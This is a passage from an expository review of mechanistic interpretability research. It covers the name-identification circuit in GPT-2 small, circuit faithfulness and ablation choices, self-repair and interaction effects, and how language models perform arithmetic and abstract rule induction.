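| Group | Heads | Where they read | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | From the word after the first "John" back to "John" | Record which word came before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name repeats, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Give the same signal by another route |
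| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the end of the prompt to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the end to "Mary" | Copy the name into the prediction |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From the end to "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they read |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varies | Move the name when the name movers are missing |

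Path patching shows that a connection matters, but not what passes along it, so Wang and colleagues tested each role separately. For the name movers, they took the residual stream at a name and multiplied it by the head's weights to simulate the head attending only to that name. The name's logit was among the five highest in more than 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

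The S-inhibition heads could steer attention by passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences that changed one signal and not the other. With both signals intact, the logit difference was 3.55. Using random names in the same positions lowered it to 2.45, while keeping the original name but inverting its position lowered it to −0.99. Across all six combinations they tried, the logit difference was approximately 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, a random or the inverted name. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal.

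That position comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching them with an altered position had at least 88 percent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name and keeping the position had less than 8 percent of that effect. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences, predicting "B" when "A" recurs after "A B". In this circuit, their output instead serves as a pointer, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how the later heads read it.

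If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the correct name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4 percent). The result fits the circuit, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

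The circuit contains no MLPs. The model could still do the task without any one MLP except the first, but removing all the later MLPs together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. These later MLPs therefore matter jointly, and the circuit describes only how the heads move information while the MLPs keep running.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it with averages. For each head and position, they averaged the activation over three-name prompts from the same template, which removes information about the particular names and keeps the grammar. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference with only the named heads left intact. C∖K is the circuit without a subset K of its heads. They proposed three criteria:

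- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit there should be some K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The circuit C had a logit difference 0.46 below the full model M's 3.56, so it keeps 87 percent of the difference. This does not prove that C includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough for the task. One of them alone would be perfectly faithful but would omit half the mechanism. The completeness test detects the omission by removing the known circuit from both C and M, which leaves C empty while M can still do the task with the second circuit.

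The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Random subsets and whole groups gave small gaps, so Wang and colleagues then searched for subsets with larger ones. At each step they sampled a few heads at random and added to K the one that changed the circuit's performance most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the full logit difference, which makes the circuit incomplete by their own criterion. The subsets mixed heads from several groups, for example two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

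A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be incomplete. A smaller circuit of 13 heads leaves out all the backup and negative name movers, yet its gap to the full model is only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. A researcher who selected circuits by faithfulness alone would have chosen the smaller circuit. Removing whole groups of heads shows that it is incomplete, because it stops working without its name movers, while the full model can still do the task without them.

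Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was only 1 percent of the logit difference. Removing S-inhibition head 8.10 after the other three lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, whereas removing backup head 9.0 lowered it from 0.45 to 0.41. The test also counts changes in either direction. Head 9.6 therefore counts as necessary even though the circuit did better without it once the other two name movers were gone, with the logit difference rising from 1.91 to 2.11.

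### How the ablation changes the score

The 87 percent figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices in such a test, including what to ablate, what to replace it with and at which token positions. Seven well-known circuit studies each combined these choices differently.

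Miller and colleagues retested the same circuit under several combinations of ablation choices. Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead cut the connections outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. With the specified positions, the median was well over 100 percent, so the components outside the circuit reduce, on balance, the model's preference for the correct name. This result is awkward because the test that produced it best matches the hypothesis. Scores fell when activations were replaced with those from a single three-name prompt instead of an average, and also when ablation covered every token position. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the ablated model preferred the wrong name.

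The circuit's score also depends on whether the researcher averages across prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 5 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4 and 2. Both average 3, so the circuit scores 100 percent if the researcher averages first, as Wang and colleagues did. If the researcher computes a percentage for each prompt first, the scores are 80 and 200 percent, with a mean of 140. A prompt on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can produce an enormous percentage, and Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands. They also found wide variation among ordinary prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

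Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, a circuit made up of connections should be tested on connections. Other choices determine what the circuit has to do. Replacing activations with their average over three-name prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Setting activations to zero destroys that information, so the circuit must also include the components that supply it. Similarly, Miller and colleagues retested a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model with averages, accuracy fell to chance, about 33 percent. When they ablated it with activations from another prompt, accuracy fell to 0 percent, because the other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer.

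A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only alongside the ablation used to compute it. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers first decide which task they expect the circuit to perform, and that they report the ablation procedure precisely.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they removed all three at once, expecting the model to fail. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They repeated path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads were now writing the name. They labeled eight of these backup name movers, based on an arbitrary threshold of 2 percent on the effect. Four also behave much like name movers in the intact model, while the others attend to both names or mainly to "John".

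The new heads account for only part of the recovery. The two negative name movers, which normally lower the correct name's logit, lowered it less after the removal, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it. The 5 percent figure therefore reflects both the new heads raising the logit for "Mary" and the change in the negative name movers.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused this behavior. Dropout disables random parts of a network during training, which favors networks that still work when parts are missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

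"The Hydra Effect" compares two measures of a layer's importance on prompts about facts. The first converts the layer's output directly into logits with the model's own final step, which gives the layer's direct effect on the leading answer. The second ablates the layer by replacing its output with one from another prompt, and measures how much the answer's logit falls. For most prompts and layers, the second measure was smaller than the first, which is surprising because ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers. In the paper's examples, later layers compensated for the ablation. Ablating the attention heads of layer 18 increased the direct effect of those in layer 20, and late MLPs, which normally push the leading answer down, pushed it down less. The compensation was partial on average, so ablating a layer usually still lowered the answer's logit.

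Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair after ablating single heads, using ordinary text instead of a chosen task. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60 percent of the head's direct contribution.

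One study ablated each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of the model's training data. For many heads, the correct token's logit fell by less than the head's direct effect, because later components made up for part of the loss. This repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. It was close to zero on some tokens and exceeded the head's original effect on others, so that the model predicted those tokens better without the head. No fixed correction can therefore recover a head's true contribution from an ablation result.

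Part of the repair needs no backup component at all. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length, a step called layer normalization. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. Without any other response, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

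In a made-up example, a token has a logit of 15, and one head contributes 0.5 of it. If S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2 percent change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30 percent of self-repair. The size of the rescaling depends on the ablation method. Among the tokens where one head in a smaller Pythia model mattered most, S/S′ exceeded 1 for about 91 percent when they replaced the head's activation with one from another prompt, 99 percent when they used an average and 100 percent when they used zero.

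Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. Only a few neurons do this on any given prompt, and they differ between prompts.

### Two heads and four runs

Backup heads are a problem for any method that tests one head at a time, as an example with two heads shows. Let Y(a, b) be 1 if the model produces the correct answer and 0 otherwise, where a and b are the states of the first and second heads. A head's state is 1 for its clean activation and 0 for its corrupted one. In the OR case either head is enough to produce the correct answer, while in the AND case the model needs both.

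| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Y(1,1), both clean | 1 | 1 |
| Y(1,0), first head clean | 1 | 0 |
| Y(0,1), second head clean | 1 | 0 |
| Y(0,0), both corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| Restoring the first head: Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 1 | 0 |
| Removing the first head: Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 0 | 1 |

Restoring one head in the corrupted run finds the OR heads but misses the AND heads, and removing one head from the clean run does the reverse. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would wrongly conclude that neither head matters in one of the two cases.

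Subtracting the effect of restoring the head from the effect of removing it gives

Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).

This is the interaction term from the mediation formulas, with the second head in place of the rest of the network. It is −1 for OR and +1 for AND. The same four values also give the effect of removing both heads, which is the sum of the two separate removal effects minus the interaction. For OR that is 0 + 0 + 1, and for AND it is 1 + 1 − 1, so both give the correct total of 1.

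### Interaction effects in the circuit

In a real model, each head works alongside hundreds of other components. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, apply the same reasoning to one head and everything that bypasses it. At the head's layer, the residual stream is the sum of the head's output h and a remainder r, made up of the stream from earlier layers and the outputs of the layer's other heads. With the subscript 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted, the two patching experiments measure

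- restoring: Y(r₀, h₁) − Y(r₀, h₀)
- removing: Y(r₁, h₁) − Y(r₁, h₀)

The second equals the first plus the interaction between the head and its bypass. Every transformer has a residual stream, so every component has a bypass and this interaction can arise anywhere in the model.

Restoring the head measures what Pearl calls the natural indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele in calling this the *pure* indirect effect, and they use "natural indirect effect" for the result of removing the head. By their derivation, interaction enters only when researchers remove a component from a clean run, although they write that it has been present in every activation patching study. Restoring a component avoids the interaction term by measuring the component against a corrupted background, which is no more neutral than a clean one.

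They also derive what determines the size of the interaction:

interaction = (h₁ − h₀)ᵀ H (r₁ − r₀)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. As a one-dimensional check, if the output is (r + h)² and r and h each go from 0 to 1, the four runs give 4, 1, 1 and 0, so the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. The second derivative is 2, so the formula also gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. The interaction is zero if the input change leaves the head or its bypass unchanged, or if the later layers respond linearly.

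Closely matched prompts should therefore produce little interaction, and in GPT-2 small they did. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of restoring them and by the effect of removing them. In a test of verb agreement, where they changed one word from singular to plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. In the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the two names but only 0.509 when they used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15. Close matching also explains why the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect for Vig and colleagues, whose pronoun prompts differed only in "she" and "he".

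Vaidyanathan and colleagues then measured every head of the name circuit in both directions, over 1,000 pairs of clean and three-name prompts. The effects below are in units of logit difference, with ranks out of all 144 heads:

| Head | Group | Restoring (rank) | Removing (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
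| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) | 0.54 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

Restoring head 9.9 has the largest effect in the model, but removing it worsens the answer only a ninth as much because other components compensate. Head 9.6 ranks second by the effect of restoring it and nearly last by the effect of removing it. Removing it improves the answer, as it did in the minimality test.

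The S-inhibition, induction and duplicate token heads show the opposite pattern, probably because the three-name prompt does not contain "Mary". Restoring an S-inhibition head can shift the name movers' attention away from a position, but it can't provide the correct name to copy. Removing the same head on the clean prompt lets the name movers attend more to "John", which makes the answer worse.

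Each ranking therefore misses a different part of the circuit. The top 26 heads by the effect of restoring them include only one of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. The top 26 by the effect of removing them include all nine, but head 9.6 and one of the backup heads rank close to the bottom. The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the restoring effect across prompts was larger than its mean.

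### Which heads depend on which

A head's interaction with the rest of the model doesn't show which components are responsible. Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked for them by removing heads in pairs and groups from the clean run. (They report the pairwise interaction with the opposite sign from the formula above.) All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head behaved like AND. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 alone causes a drop of 1.21, and removing induction head 5.5 alone causes a drop of 1.08, for a sum of 2.30. Removing both causes a drop of only about 1.79, because the S-inhibition head has less to pass on once the induction head's signal is missing.

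The backup heads did not all behave like backups for the name movers. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have negative interactions with the model as a whole, but removing the name movers changed their removal effects by no more than 0.02. If they stood in for the name movers, those effects should have grown. The removal effect of head 10.2 did grow, from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). A head's negative interaction is therefore evidence that something covers for it, but not that the head covers for the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues can tell these cases apart only because they tested the groups jointly.

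The sign of the interaction also doesn't show whether a head supports the answer. Negative name mover 10.7 and induction head 5.5 both have positive interactions, but 5.5 supports the answer and 10.7 works against it. The harm from 10.7 halves when 8.6 is missing, presumably because less attention then goes to "Mary". It turns into a small benefit when the name movers are missing.

Group effects also complicate faithfulness. Removing the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already gone, because those heads then pushed the output toward the wrong name. A faithfulness test measures only the effect with the circuit intact.

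Similar overlap appears outside the name task. When a prompt says a war or other event lasts "from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small prefers endings above 32. Earlier work described the early MLPs mostly as a chain in which each uses the output of earlier ones. Removing the layer 1 MLP lowered the score by 0.374, and removing the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891, so each partly compensates for the loss of the other.

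### Searching beyond single heads

Testing every head of GPT-2 small in both directions takes 288 patched runs for each pair of prompts, plus the two ordinary runs. Testing all pairs of heads in one direction takes 10,296 patched runs, which is feasible for a model this small. But interactions can involve three or more heads, and 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search over combinations could guarantee finding every interaction, and that such a search is impractical for current models.

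They advise researchers to measure the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. If it is small for every head, removing heads and restoring them produce the same ranking, and single-head effects are a reasonable basis for choosing which heads to study. A large negative value suggests that other components can substitute for the head, while a large positive value suggests that the head works only when others are active. In both cases, researchers should test heads in groups. Single-head values can still miss interactions within a group, so small values do not prove that the heads act independently.

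Choosing closely matched prompts reduces the interaction but can also hide evidence that a head matters. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of using three new ones, the interaction disappeared, but ranking by removal left all four induction heads out of the top 26. If the swap keeps the repeated name in the same position, a head that signals the position gives the same output in both prompts, so patching it changes nothing.

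Success on artificial test cases also doesn't guarantee that a circuit-finding method will work on real language models. Researchers often test these methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from known algorithms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such models, so a method that ranks heads one at a time could recover those circuits perfectly and still fail on GPT-2.

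To shorten the search, they propose clustering heads by function and then removing whole clusters. The seven groups of the name circuit give only 128 combinations to try, instead of 67 million. However, Wang and colleagues had to work out those groups by hand. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest automating this step but haven't shown that it works. Clustering also assumes that the model divides the task among distinct groups of heads. If many heads each do a little of every part of the task, their interactions are hard to interpret and there may be no natural clusters to remove.

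## Arithmetic: which layers carry operands and results

An arithmetic question usually doesn't contain its answer, so the model has to compute it rather than just copy it from the prompt, as attention heads do in the name task. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used mediation analysis to find where this computation happens in small models, none with more than 7 billion parameters.

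### From the operands to the last token

Stolfo and colleagues mainly studied GPT-J, the 28-layer model from the editing experiments. They asked it questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?", using six templates for each of the four basic operations, operands up to 300, and two solved examples before each question. GPT-J answered 67.8 percent correctly overall, with accuracy ranging from 40.8 percent for division to 82.8 percent for multiplication.

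The researchers built pairs of questions that differed only in the operands. They patched the output of one MLP or attention layer at a time, at a single token, from one question (the source) into the run of the other (the target). Their measure of the indirect effect is

IE = ½ × [(P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′)]

Here r is the answer to the source question and r′ the answer to the target question. P is a probability in the ordinary target run, and P\* is the same probability after the replacement. If a replacement raises the probability of r from 1 to 3 percent and lowers that of r′ from 60 to 40 percent, the two terms are 2 and 0.5, and the effect is 1.25. The first term can dominate because r usually starts with a low probability, but the same locations stood out when Stolfo and colleagues used differences in log probability instead.

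Large effects appeared in the first MLP at the operand tokens and, at the last token, in the attention of layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. The early effect is unsurprising because the changed numbers enter the network there. Stolfo and colleagues proposed that attention then carries the operands to the end of the prompt, where the later MLPs compute the result. Changing the operation instead of the operands produced a similar pattern of effects.

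### Same result, different operands

These effects alone don't support that division of labor. Changing the operands normally changes the result too, so a component could have a large effect because it carries either one. Stolfo and colleagues therefore built pairs with different operands and the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18.

A component that carries only the result, 32, has the same output for both questions, so replacing that output changes nothing. Replacing the output of a component that carries the first operand changes 14 to 25, so the model has to add 25 and 18, which makes 43. This control should therefore remove the effects of components that carry the result but preserve those of components that carry operands.

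The attention layers kept roughly the same profile, with a peak at layer 13 in both experiments. The MLPs at layers 19 and 20 lost most of their effect. To summarize the change, Stolfo and colleagues computed the share of the total MLP effect that comes from the second half of the layers at the last token, after taking log(IE + 1) for each MLP:

| Model and questions | Share, random operands (%) | Share, same result (%) |
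|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8 | 4.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1 | 7.5 |
| Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) | 33.5 | 7.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands, fine-tuned | 24.7 | 13.6 |

The formula exaggerates the fall in the raw effects. When r and r′ are the same number, it reduces to (P\* − P)² / (2PP\*), which squares the change in probability, so small changes almost vanish. The shares are a fairer comparison because every MLP in a column is measured the same way. Stolfo and colleagues also reached the same conclusions with the log-probability measure, which doesn't square the change.

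The control could also show a low effect if a component were the only route for both operands, because replacing its output would swap 14 and 18 for 25 and 7 together, and the answer would still be 32. Another test makes this explanation less likely for layers 19 and 20. In same-result pairs, replacements in those layers were the most likely to turn a wrong answer into the correct one, as expected if they bring in a correctly computed result. Replacements in layers 14 to 17 were the most likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

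The separation is weaker for questions with three operands. Fine-tuning raised Pythia's accuracy on these questions from 0.9 to 39.7 percent and nearly doubled the late MLPs' share of the effect. But holding the result constant only halved that share, so these layers probably still carry operands or intermediate results.

The late site is also fairly specific to arithmetic. Its share was 8.7 percent when GPT-J only retrieved a number from the prompt ("Paul has…"), and 4.2 percent for factual questions, where the main site was in the early MLPs at the subject. Within layer 19, Stolfo and colleagues compared the 400 output dimensions with the largest effects on each task. Half were the same for sums in digits and sums in words, but only 22 to 23 percent were the same for arithmetic and number retrieval. The overlap between arithmetic and factual questions was at chance, about 10 percent.

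### The same map from different algorithms

The map shows where the operands arrive and where the result appears, but not how the model computes it. A model could add 25 and 7 digit by digit, adding 5 and 7, writing down 2 and carrying 1. It could instead have one group of neurons that favors every number from 25 to 35 and another that favors every number ending in 2, so that 32 is the only number both groups favor. In either case, attention has to bring the operands to the last token, and the late MLPs write a result that doesn't depend on which operands produced it. Replacing whole MLP outputs can therefore give the same map for both algorithms, and holding the result constant while changing the operands doesn't distinguish them either.

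*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a long-running dispute over whether language models compute sums by an algorithm or by combining heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued for heuristics by examining the late MLPs. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" that the model answered correctly. They used the same effect formula and found a similar route. Few attention heads mattered, and each copied information from a single position to the last one. A classifier could decode the answer at the last position from layer 16 onward. Their circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 when the other components were replaced by their averages.

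They then patched individual MLP neurons. Each neuron has a fixed vector of output weights, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation on the input. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to preserve most of the behavior. One neuron in layer 24 was highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output weights raised the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons responded when an operand fell in a certain range, when it had a certain remainder after division by some number, or when the two operands were equal. Each neuron adds a little to the correct answer's logit, and the combined contributions of many neurons make that logit the highest.

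Nikankin and colleagues automatically sorted neurons by the type of rule they follow. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped by more than 60 percent with the prompts that the rule predicts. This classified 91 percent of the 3,200 selected neurons for each operation. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on prompts to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and generally lowered it less on other prompts. Removing the neurons whose rules matched a particular prompt also lowered accuracy far more than removing an equal number of neurons with unrelated rules.

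Prompts that the model got wrong matched more rule neurons on average than prompts it got right, so its mistakes don't come from a shortage of rules. But the neurons matched by the failed prompts contributed slightly less to the correct answer's logit.

These experiments give good evidence that the labels predict when a neuron matters, but weaker evidence that the rules work independently, because removing a neuron does not show whether its effect depended on other neurons. Nikankin and colleagues also defined the rule types by inspecting activation patterns, and they acknowledge that people may impose their own abstractions on the model this way.

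Decoding a component's output into number tokens can't replace ablating the component. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an arithmetic circuit in which one late attention head's output, converted to logits, ranked the correct answer first for 16.2 percent of prompts, the second-best result among the late heads. Yet the head attended mainly to the start of the text, not to the operands, and removing it left accuracy at 100 percent.

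### How well do methods locate the circuit?

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared methods for finding circuits on common tasks and models. Each method ranks the connections in a model. The benchmark then builds circuits of increasing size, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, and replaces everything outside with activations from another prompt. For each circuit C it computes

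f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N the full model and ∅ the model with every component replaced. Plotting f against circuit size gives a curve and two scores:

- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR):** the area under the curve. Higher is better, so the score favors circuits that perform the task strongly.
- **Circuit-model distance (CMD):** the area between the curve and f = 1. Lower is better, so the score favors circuits that behave like the full model, including components that work against the answer.

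If f were 1.3 at every size, the CPR would be 1.3, which looks excellent, but the CMD would be 0.3 because the circuit outperforms the model it is meant to explain.

Patching every connection separately is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates the effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the logit difference. A refined version, integrated gradients, averages this gradient over several points between the two inputs. These are CMD scores for Llama-3.1 8B:

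| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, connections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs, connections | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, neurons | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

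Integrated gradients on the inputs did best on average across the benchmark, with an arithmetic CPR of 0.99. Information flow routes, which score connections by vector similarity instead of intervention, did worse than random on the name task but much better on arithmetic. Scores also vary by model. On the name task, exact patching of each connection scored 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because exact patching is slow. They also suggest that testing connections separately can mispredict the effect of removing many together, as with the backup heads.

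The arithmetic scores come only from Llama-3.1, so they can't show variation between models. The other models were left out because GPT-2 couldn't do the sums, and Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split numbers into single digits. A score near zero also doesn't imply a tiny circuit. If f were 0 for every circuit with up to 1 percent of the connections and 1 for every circuit with 2 percent or more, the CMD would be only about 0.01.

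### Searching for the carry

The benchmark also tests whether a model uses the algorithm for written addition, in which the carry is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. If the model computes the carry, some part of its activity should behave like this variable. For example, 17 + 25 = 42 has a carry and 30 + 47 = 77 doesn't, so transferring only the carry from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

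Mueller and colleagues searched the residual stream for such a part with several methods, including distributed alignment search, which learns a set of directions in activation space and patches only the activity along them. In Llama-3.1, this patching produced the expected answer in 65 percent of cases at the best layer and 54 percent on average. Results for Gemma-2 were at chance.

Even the partial success in Llama-3.1 is doubtful. Half the tests used pairs such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, which differ in the carry but have the same tens digits. Removing the carry from 17 + 75 should change 92 to 82, but 82 is also the answer to 11 + 71. A component that holds only the tens digit of the answer therefore passes the test without representing a carry. The method failed on random pairs, where the two explanations predict different answers.

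Methods can find connections that reproduce a model's arithmetic almost perfectly, while the search for a carry, a central variable of the obvious algorithm, fails in the same model. The model may not use a carry, or it may represent one in a form that these methods can't find.

### Revisions from 2026

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the rule neurons depend on how a question is written. In three Llama-3 models, they ranked neurons separately for symbolic sums, word problems and Python code. Many of the highest-ranked neurons were shared across all three formats and tended to follow the same types of rule. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying the shared neurons' activations into the failed run corrected more than 97 percent of errors in addition and subtraction.

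This supports a common final stage, but copying activations from late neurons may supply the finished answer. The errors could still arise earlier, when the model extracts the operands from a story or a program. Naganna and colleagues cite evidence that the attention connections carrying operands to the last token in plain sums are not enough for word problems or code.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B does addition and answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?", and found more organization than a collection of separate rules would suggest. Using distributed alignment search, they located the step that combines the two inputs in the layer 18 MLP, at the last token, for every task. They then selected the 28 neurons in that MLP whose output weights best matched the directions that carry the sum. Setting these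 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the others in that MLP to zero left it at 86 percent.

The 28 neurons form groups that respond periodically to the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group represents the sum as an angle on a circle. With a period of 10, for example, 22 and 32 have the same angle because they end in the same digit, but with a period of 100 their angles differ. The neurons in a group write vectors that together point to the angle, so no single neuron needs to represent it fully. Two neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and removing them shifts probability from the correct answer to its neighbors.

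Nikankin and colleagues would count a neuron that responds to remainders as a separate rule, but here it is one part of a joint calculation. Such a calculation could also explain why Mueller and colleagues did not find a carry in Llama-3.1, since angles can represent the sum of two whole numbers without processing their digits one at a time.

To test whether the model uses the same process for months as for ordinary addition, Feucht and colleagues transferred its activity from "six months after August" into addition prompts. The model tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8. It sometimes answered 114 but never a month. It therefore seems to add first and convert 14 to February later. They did not determine how the model makes this conversion, and they studied only one model.

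The result doesn't settle how other models add, or how any model handles longer numbers. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work that found separate circuits for ones, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. It also cites a study that attributes off-by-one answers in long additions to noise in an internal carry signal.

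## Abstract rule induction: mediation and similarity used together

In the arithmetic experiments, mediation showed where a sum appears in the network but not how the model computes it. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler task, using mediation to find the attention heads involved and RSA to examine what those heads represent.

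Each prompt contains two complete three-token sequences and a third that the model must finish, all following the same rule. The last token repeats the first under the ABA rule and the second under the ABB rule. The researchers drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary. For example, one prompt consists of "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe", and the correct next token is "ks". Because the tokens are arbitrary, the model can't rely on associations between them and has to use the pattern of repetition. Psychologists have used similar sequences to test whether seven-month-old infants learn rules. Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, completed 95 percent of 2,000 such prompts correctly.

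### Three proposed stages

Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head do the work, one after another:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the third item of each complete example. They find which of the two earlier items matches it and write that item's role, A for the first item or B for the second. The result is A after "iac ilege iac" and B after "ilege iac iac".
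2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third items of the complete examples, where the roles are now stored, and predict the role of the missing item.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, turn the predicted role back into a token. If the role is A, they attend to "ks" in the unfinished example and copy it into the prediction.

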